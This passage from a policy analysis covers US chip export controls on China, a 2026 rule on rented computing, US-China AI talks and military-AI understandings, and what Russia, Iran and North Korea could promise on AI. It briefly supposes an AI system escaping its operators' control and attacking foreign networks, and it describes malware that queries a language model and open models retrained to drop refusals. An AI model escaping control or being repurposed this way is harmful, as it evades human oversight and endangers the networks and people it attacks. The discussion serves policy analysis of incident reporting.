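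| 16 November 2026 | Tighter: rule on data centres in third countries | |
| 19 November 2026 | The new rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November 2026 | | Bessent reports an understanding on military AI |

Companies kept finding ways around the controls. Nvidia responded to the first rule by designing slower chips that fell just within its limits, and a year later the Bureau changed the limits to cover those chips too. At the time, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press predictions that updates would follow at least once a year. The next big update came in December 2024. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), it covered high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, and extended American authority to more foreign-made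 goods.

Researchers had also found that Huawei's AI processors contained silicon that Taiwan's TSMC had made and sold to a different Chinese company. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories further procedures for checking such orders.

The United States then loosened its controls for several reasons. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments had protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it. The H20 and H200 decisions resulted from Trump's trade diplomacy and Nvidia's lobbying.

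### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The October 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included renting.

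According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The press release is dated 15 November, but law firms date the rule to 16 November.

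A company now needs a licence to send AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that it knows will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau measures the amount in "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold for a data centre is 12 million, or 758 H100s according to The National Law Review.

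That is a small data centre by the standards of the leading AI companies, but large enough for serious work. The treaty drafted for MIRI would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 757 H100s, just below the new American threshold, would reach that limit in about 15 days at the efficiency the treaty's drafters assumed. The American rule therefore restricts how much training Chinese companies can do on foreign chips, without setting a safety limit on what they may train.

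If data centres share work over a network, the Bureau adds their computing power together. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected centres, but it would struggle to combine them in one large training run.

Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to show how it screens its clients, the Bureau will presume that the seller knew about any forbidden use. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the Bureau can add countries to this list, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)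 describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

The rule has two large gaps. It leaves out systems that recommend products or videos, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could still rent those chips, and Washington could watch them or switch them off much more easily than chips in Malaysia.

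The Bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already banned this renting where Chinese companies were a data centre's main users. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. A data-centre owner who followed the rules as most lawyers understood them may now face punishment, which gives owners less reason to comply with future rules.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

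Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the chip controls, and many who describe their effects have a stake in the answer.

The controls have probably reduced China's computing power a good deal. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. But those clusters made up only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and China has reasons to hide its clusters because some of its chips are smuggled. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

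Smuggling has made up some of the shortfall. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The most prominent current suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to Outlook India, Bessent said that four government agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with American rules.

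The effect on the quality of Chinese models looks smaller. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which performed close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the 2022 limits and sold it legally for about seven months, until the October 2023 rule barred it. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the first rule was too loose, but it is weaker evidence of how Chinese companies fare under the later ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained a few months earlier that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

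A shortage of chips also limits what a company can do with a model after training it. The company may be able to train one good system but lack the computing power to serve millions of users or run many experiments at once. Comparing models' test scores would not reveal this limit.

China's chip industry has grown under the controls but still lacks capacity. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose processor was more advanced than many had thought Chinese factories could make. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the lithography machine needed to make the most advanced chips, though it had not yet produced working chips.

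By November 2026, Chinese buyers were turning down chips that Washington allowed them to buy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. He was defending American policy and may have overstated the lag. The shortage of orders is easier to believe, because Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. Beijing seems willing to accept worse chips for a while to make itself harder to punish later.

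These effects would complicate an agreement to pause AI development. In Gan's model, a laggard that starts further behind needs longer to catch up in secret, so the leader has more time to notice. Controls that widened the American lead would make a pause easier to enforce, but they would also make China less willing to sign one, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

### Denial or pressure

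A government that penalizes another to change its conduct has to tell it what conduct would end the penalty. The chip rules name no such conduct. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the 2022 and 2023 controls, it said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and called the best American chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

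None of these chip controls would entitle China to more chips, however many AI safety commitments it signed, so they give it no additional reason to keep those commitments. This doesn't count against the controls as a way to deny China a military capability, which is what their supporters want.

In practice, American officials have relaxed the controls in exchange for minerals and money, but for no known commitment on AI safety. Bessent called the restrictions on the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks of 2025. That autumn Washington suspended for a year its rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries, as part of a truce in which China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Trump allowed H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he told Fox News in November 2026 that Nvidia's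 Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once better ones existed.

It could still ask for one. The November rule requires officials to judge licences for data centres case by case, and rented computing suits a staged bargain because the supplier can cut it off. But the offer has to be worth something to Beijing. Weak demand for the H200 suggests that second-rate chips would give it little reason to agree, while offering the best ones would defeat the purpose of the controls.

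### From Geneva to the incident channel

The first official AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. American diplomats and White House officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America, protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement. They announced no second round before Biden left office, although the Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024.

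Trump's summits with Xi in 2026 dealt mainly with trade, and the Beijing meeting in May led to a Board of Trade. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the Beijing and Washington summits together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The specific arrangements appeared in September.

On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House published a list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The list included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for AI incidents, according to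 Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both governments confirmed the channel the next day, CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A channel of this kind could keep China from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI system built by an American company escaped its operators' control and broke into Chinese networks, a quick warning from Washington could influence whether Beijing treated the intrusion as an attack. But the warning would help only if Chinese officials believed it, and they would have reason to doubt it because a government that really was attacking would send the same message.

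Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A useful agreement would have to settle both. Otherwise a government that kept quiet about an accident could claim it wasn't serious enough to report.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the plans on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange would go further than RAND thought wise.

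### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by the end of the month, so the leaders' meeting may have been the only result of the November deadline. HeadTopics, which compiles other outlets' reports, still said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" an incident mechanism. If that is right, the channel announced in September had hardly advanced.

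The main result became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must take part in every military decision an AI system makes, and that AI must not act on its own in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

Bessent had described two different rules. One, that people must take part in any military decision, would seem to forbid the guns on some warships that can fire on incoming missiles without a human order. The other, a ban on autonomy in major actions, would probably allow them. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

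A human may also be involved in every decision without deciding very much, as a general would be if he approved forty targets a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's report that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He added that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to act faster than their opponents. The United States is moving in a similar direction. Its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

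The Chinese account is much vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump they should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it, because Xi has said much the same in speeches unrelated to weapons.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
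|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using a term both sides had accepted | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", in the foreign ministry's words as reported by The Express Tribune |
| The incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Military AI | People involved in any military decision; no autonomy in major actions | AI should remain under human control; no military rule in the published account |
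| Wider rules | Trump opposes global regulation but accepts "moderate" rules | Xi wants the two countries to coordinate on AI security |
| Chip controls | Bessent supports them and says competition doesn't affect the military understanding | Absent from the account of the leaders' meeting; the commerce ministry threatens countermeasures |

The Lima statement was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking also had clearer official backing, because both presidents announced it in person. Officials who want to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding would first have to prove that China had accepted it.

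### Trump's refusal to be bound

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. VOA reported that he also thought the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Xi asked for cooperation on safety at the same summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's official account did not describe any specific mechanism that the leaders had agreed on.

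Trump softened his position within days. Frudd quotes him as announcing "joint guardrails" with China and telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Chinese officials preparing for the next meeting would have trouble telling which of these statements was American policy.

Chinese leaders have been more consistent. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements and finds signs of interest in global AI governance since at least 2017. In July 2026, for example, Xi called for early warning systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". But MIRI wants a treaty and was looking for encouraging quotations, and none of them commits China to a limit that inspectors could check.

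China also has less to lose from such rules while it is behind. A government that trails can sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit if the leader does. The United States has the opposite incentive, which helps explain why Trump resists global rules more openly. China's support for binding limits would be more convincing if it agreed to one that worked against its own interests.

For now, American policy resembles the R Street Institute's recommendation before the summit in May to keep talking but sign nothing that limits either side. This protects each government from relying on a promise by the other that it can't check.

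### Three claims about controls and talks

The dates count against the claim that chip controls stop China from discussing AI safety. Xi agreed to official AI talks 29 days after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. In November 2026 he met Trump on the day the rule on data centres took effect. Naval and air officers from the two countries also met in Shanghai that week to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

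When China has broken off security talks, Taiwan has usually been the reason. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The first chip rule came two months later. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It has answered chip controls mostly with trade measures. The day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in chips.

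Controls may still make the talks less productive. Chinese officials spent part of the Geneva meeting complaining about the controls, and the blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence makes joint testing harder. Official AI talks also paused for a long time after the United States tightened the controls in December 2024 and early 2025, though a change of president and a tariff war are enough to explain the gap.

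The evidence that controls bring China into talks is weaker still. Some of the rules did precede talks, but Chinese leaders had asked for international cooperation on AI well before October 2022. The September 2026 arrangements came after Washington had spent more than a year mostly relaxing its controls. If the controls had been driving China to negotiate, Beijing would probably have offered safety commitments in exchange for chips, and there is no public sign that it has. One could reply that the controls remained far stricter than before 2022 and that China was responding to their combined effect. The dates neither rule this out nor support it.

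The remaining claim, that controls and talks run independently, fits best, with one important exception. Neither seems to have had much influence on the content of the other. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and Xi raised no public objection to the chip rule when they met. The rule also had domestic causes. Megaspeed had come under suspicion, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a related scandal, and Republicans had just lost control of Congress to Democrats who were expected to investigate the administration's handling of chips.

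The exception is timing. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before his trip. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters on the day of the announcement. The prospect of a summit may have led to a milder rule, aimed at data centres in Malaysia and Singapore rather than at China's own purchases. In this case the talks probably affected the controls more than the reverse.

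The United States also chose to keep the controls and the talks separate. The Bureau of Industry and Security disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also led the preparations for the incident channel. He could have linked the two by offering licences for rented computing in return for, say, test results on the largest Chinese models. No such offer is known, so four years of controls and talks can't show whether China would accept one.

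## Russia, Iran and North Korea: what they could promise on AI

Other governments want China to limit what it trains because Chinese companies could build some of the most dangerous systems. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody in Russia, Iran or North Korea builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. If Iran promised not to train such a system, it would give up nothing, and keeping the promise wouldn't show whether it could keep a harder one.

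The promises worth having from these three governments are about harm they could do with limited resources. They can use other people's models for hacking and fraud, or put AI into weapons. They could also shelter a project that another country had banned, or hide an accident that spread across borders.

### Computing power and models

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. Russia is stronger in AI than Iran or North Korea. Sputnik's *Putin’s Key Statements at the APEC Business Summit* (2026) reports Vladimir Putin's claim that Russian language models are among the best in the world, but gives no test results. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen* says that Russia lacks the industrial base of the United States or China, and that working with Beijing could make it more dependent on Chinese technology.

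Russia's main AI developers are the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex. Sber published a model of about 700 billion parameters in November 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. Yandex says it built one of its main 2025 models on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Russia can still buy some good chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900. If all were H100s in one cluster, a training run on them would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a day and a half. But leading American companies were already using clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

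Iran has less AI capability than Russia. Iranian developers have adapted Meta's free Llama models to Persian, and the government has been building a national AI platform with Sharif University in Tehran. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, the AI official Emadeddin Fatemizadeh said that an incident on 6 April 2026, during the war, damaged much of the university's computing equipment. He described the equipment as purely civilian.

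Nobody outside North Korea has a reliable count of its chips. The UN Security Council has banned sales of computers to the country since 2017, though smugglers get some through. No North Korean laboratory is known to have trained a large language model, and in 2025 state media appeared to show researchers in Pyongyang using ChatGPT.

### Russia

Russia opposes new rules on military AI. In December 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the danger of AI in nuclear command.

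Russia's vote against the resolution doesn't show that it wants machines to launch its missiles. Britain, France and the United States also voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. China, which had affirmed the same rule in Lima, abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. Russia is not known to have made a comparable promise. It keeps a Cold War system called Perimeter, which is meant to pass on launch orders if an attack kills the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers would still have to act before any missile launched.

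On the same day, Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* asks an expert group to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, so that negotiations can follow. In November 2026, the Russian outlet 72news relayed a report that UN talks on these weapons had been delayed until 2028. It also quoted Russia's UN mission as saying it saw no reason for further limits on military AI. Russia is using drones with AI guidance in Ukraine, so accepting a limit would be a real military sacrifice.

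Russia takes a different line on civilian AI and has proposed its own UN resolution. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays a UN press release, gives 47. The United States and the European Union objected. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The full Assembly is due to vote in December, but its resolutions aren't binding. The draft is mostly about access and leaves out Russia's most dangerous uses of AI.

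Putin also discussed AI at the leaders' meetings in Shenzhen that month, mainly as a business opportunity. In Republic World's *Putin Touts Russia's 'Leading Position' in Peaceful Nuclear Energy* (2026), he offers to share Russian expertise on terms that "guarantee sovereignty and security". Russia's ambassador to China had gone further beforehand, calling common rules for AI an absolute priority, according to TASS's *Russia plans to discuss rules for implementation of AI at APEC summit*.

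Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, quotes Putin as saying that he, Trump and Xi discussed AI's opportunities and threats at their three-way meeting. He didn't say who raised the subject or what anyone proposed. The declaration they issued, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, has four points, and none mentions AI. Putin acknowledges in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the declaration is not binding.

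Komsomolskaya Pravda, a Russian tabloid, reported that Putin and the other Asia-Pacific leaders had signed a treaty setting common AI rules, but the document was almost certainly a declaration. Their forum works by voluntary commitments, and Trump had just told its members that he opposed global regulation of AI.

Outsiders know only part of how Russian hackers use AI. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber security agency described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence. Once inside a computer, the program prompted a Qwen model to generate commands, then ran them to find and copy documents. Google called this the first case it had seen of malware querying a language model in a live operation, though a competent hacker could have written the same commands in advance.

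China has the most leverage over Russia, because it buys Russian oil and supplies much of the electronics in Russian weapons. China hasn't used that leverage to end the war in Ukraine, so it is unlikely to use it over hacking. The United States can offer to lift sanctions. Direct US pressure worked in January 2022, when Russian police arrested members of the criminal hacking group REvil at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended.

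### Iran

Iran has asked for limits on military AI, but mostly ones that would bind its enemies. It did not vote against the resolution on nuclear command, which nine states opposed, but it abstained on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In November 2026, Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026) reported that Iran's UN ambassador wanted the technology used only for peaceful purposes and demanded reparations for American attacks. Iran also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, signed the WAICO agreement and voted for Russia's resolution in the Second Committee, according to the Russian outlet Nakanune.

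Its most detailed position came at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tehran Times' *Iran offers proposals at Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists five proposals from Fatemizadeh:

- a regional academy to train AI specialists
- a regional fund for new companies
- a digital free zone for AI businesses
- laws and regional rules to deter destructive military uses of AI against civilians
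- shared data centres for non-military work

Only the rules on military use would restrict anyone, and they would still allow armed forces to use AI against each other. Iran would gain little from these rules unless Israel accepted them too.

The shared data centres might be more useful, though Fatemizadeh presented them as a development measure rather than a safety measure. If a neutral country such as Oman hosted one, Iranian researchers could use its chips while the operator kept records of large jobs. Iran would lose access if it used the centre for something forbidden. This would be a staged bargain based on cloud access, and it would not require Iran to give foreigners a list of its own computers, which the government will not want to do when it says that some at its universities have been damaged in a war.

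Google's threat intelligence group reported in January 2025 that Iranian state hackers used its Gemini model more than any other country's state hackers did. They mostly researched targets, wrote deceptive emails and looked for known software flaws. In February 2026 Google described an Iranian group, APT42, using Gemini to study people it wanted to deceive and to invent plausible reasons for contacting them. At that point Google had not seen state hackers gain a fundamentally new ability from AI. More capable models have appeared since, so this finding may be out of date.

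The United States has the most to offer Iran, including the release of frozen money and an end to the bombing, but Iran has little reason to trust its offers. China was buying most of Iran's exported oil before the war and could press Tehran more quietly. The United States and China would probably use their leverage on uranium before AI.

### North Korea

North Korea votes with Russia. It opposed the 2025 resolutions on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, and in 2026 it co-sponsored Russia's resolution along with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua. It has signed neither the New Delhi declaration nor the WAICO agreement.

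North Korea's nuclear law is more alarming than its votes. Since 2022 the law has provided for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have orders to fire without waiting for Kim Jong Un. But a government that fears losing its leader in a surprise attack has a motive to hand some of the decision to software. Kim also watched tests of AI attack drones in 2025 and said the armed forces should give such weapons top priority.

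The best-documented North Korean use of AI is earning money. Thousands of North Korean programmers, many of them living in China and Russia, take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that they earned $250–600 million a year. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them had used its Claude model to invent work histories, pass technical interviews and do their daily work. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without it. The government used to have to train such workers for years, so AI may have removed the main limit on the scheme.

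North Korea also steals cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, although there is no public evidence that the thieves needed AI. With so much to gain from theft, a promise to stop would be hard to buy. In the compliance condition, t is large, and sanctions have already pushed the payoff for complying close to the payoff for getting caught.

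China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade, and Russia now supports the country too by paying it for shells and soldiers. Either could hurt the scheme even if Pyongyang promised nothing. Security Council sanctions required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. If China and Russia complied, foreign companies should see fewer applicants with false identities connecting from those countries, although some of the workers would reappear elsewhere.

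Company reports on all three states cover only what each developer sees on its own service and chooses to publish. A careful hacker who runs a free model on his own computer won't appear in them. Iran's lead in Google's figures may reflect how careless its hackers are as much as how active they are.

### What isolation can still deny them

Anthropic or Google can close a North Korean account, but no company can withdraw an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from people who already have a copy. Those people can cheaply retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

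Isolation therefore delays access to AI abilities, though the delay may be short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. It later estimated an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones. The averages probably differ in part because Meta, an American company, published the leading open models for much of the earlier period. Epoch also estimated in 2025 that a model small enough to run on one expensive gaming graphics card could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

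These figures rely on test scores, and developers can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at long, untidy tasks such as breaking into a company's network. An average may also hide a longer gap in the one ability that matters. Companies test models for months before releasing them, so the most advanced models are ahead of the public ones. A single release can also change the gap, and outsiders could no longer measure it if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

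Downloading a model is also easier than running it for many users. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has a trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. North Korea could probably smuggle in that many, but it would have much more trouble getting the thousands it would need to run many hacking agents at once or to train a competitive model of its own.

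Export controls can still limit scale, and a few months' delay has some value. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, companies have time to repair their systems with it before an open model catches up, but the delay helps only if they do so. It does almost nothing against false job applications, which open models can already write.

Isolation also makes misuse harder to detect. A state that can't use foreign AI services has more reason to run open models privately, where nobody can monitor it. Google and Anthropic learned what Iranian and North Korean operators were doing because those operators were using their products. That supports continued monitoring for misuse, but it hardly justifies welcoming such operators as customers.

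### Channels for a promise that others could check

| Channel | Whom it reaches | What it could produce | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | All three | A duty not to shelter hackers or banned AI projects | Complaints with deadlines, and public findings on the answers |
| Chinese mediation | North Korea and Iran most easily | Removal of online workers; limits on rented computing | Chinese willingness to cut supplies and share records |
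| Military hotlines | Russia; North Korea through the UN Command | Warnings of AI accidents | An agreed definition, a time limit and regular test calls |
| Expert contacts | Mostly Russia and Iran | Definitions and test methods for governments to adopt | Official permission and joint trials |

The UN includes nearly every state but requires little of them on AI. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) says the Global Dialogue gives every government an equal seat, but mentions no power to investigate. A separate UN body on cyber security looks more promising. It first met in July 2026, according to Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). UN members had already accepted a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber attacks, and they have a directory of officials to contact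 about incidents.

Governments could extend that norm to companies that move abroad to escape a limit on AI training. If one built a large data centre in Siberia, satellites could show the building and its power supply, and other governments could name it in a complaint. The Russian government would then have perhaps ten days to explain what was inside or admit visitors. Others could easily record whether it had answered, though not whether the answer was true. Russia has little to lose by accepting such a rule today, because it has few chips to offer these companies. It might be less willing once a strict limit gave them a reason to move there.

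China would be a more influential mediator. It hosted six years of talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and it could make access to Chinese cloud services conditional on good conduct. But Beijing has tolerated North Korean programmers for years, and it would be policing a partner partly for America's benefit. Other governments would also need to see enough Chinese records to know that it had acted.

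Hotlines could support a narrower promise to report dangerous AI incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through the centres they already used to exchange missile notices. The Obama administration used this channel in 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the message but denied the charge. An AI agreement could require each side to report within an hour if it lost control of a system that was attacking foreign networks. Investigators could later compare the time of the report with the victims' records. This would expose a late or false report only after the damage was done, but it might still lead that side to report more honestly the next time.

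North Korea stopped answering South Korea's hotlines in April 2023, but the American-led UN Command has kept a telephone line to the North Korean army. Iran and the United States have no comparable military line, so warnings would have to go through a mediator such as Oman, perhaps too slowly to help.

The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen is the obvious place to ask Russia to accept the rule Washington and Beijing affirmed in Lima, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody could inspect the command software, but officers could explain to each other which steps between a warning and a launch need a human decision. Each side could then compare the explanations with its own intelligence and with how the others' forces behave in exercises.

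Scientists could help governments prepare AI commitments, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. Russian and American weapons experts know each other from the 1990s, though many have retired. Iranian computer scientists publish abroad and could help define AI incidents if their government and American sanctions officials allowed it. Expert contacts are least likely to work with North Korea, which lets very few scientists speak freely to foreigners and whose nuclear law causes the most worry.
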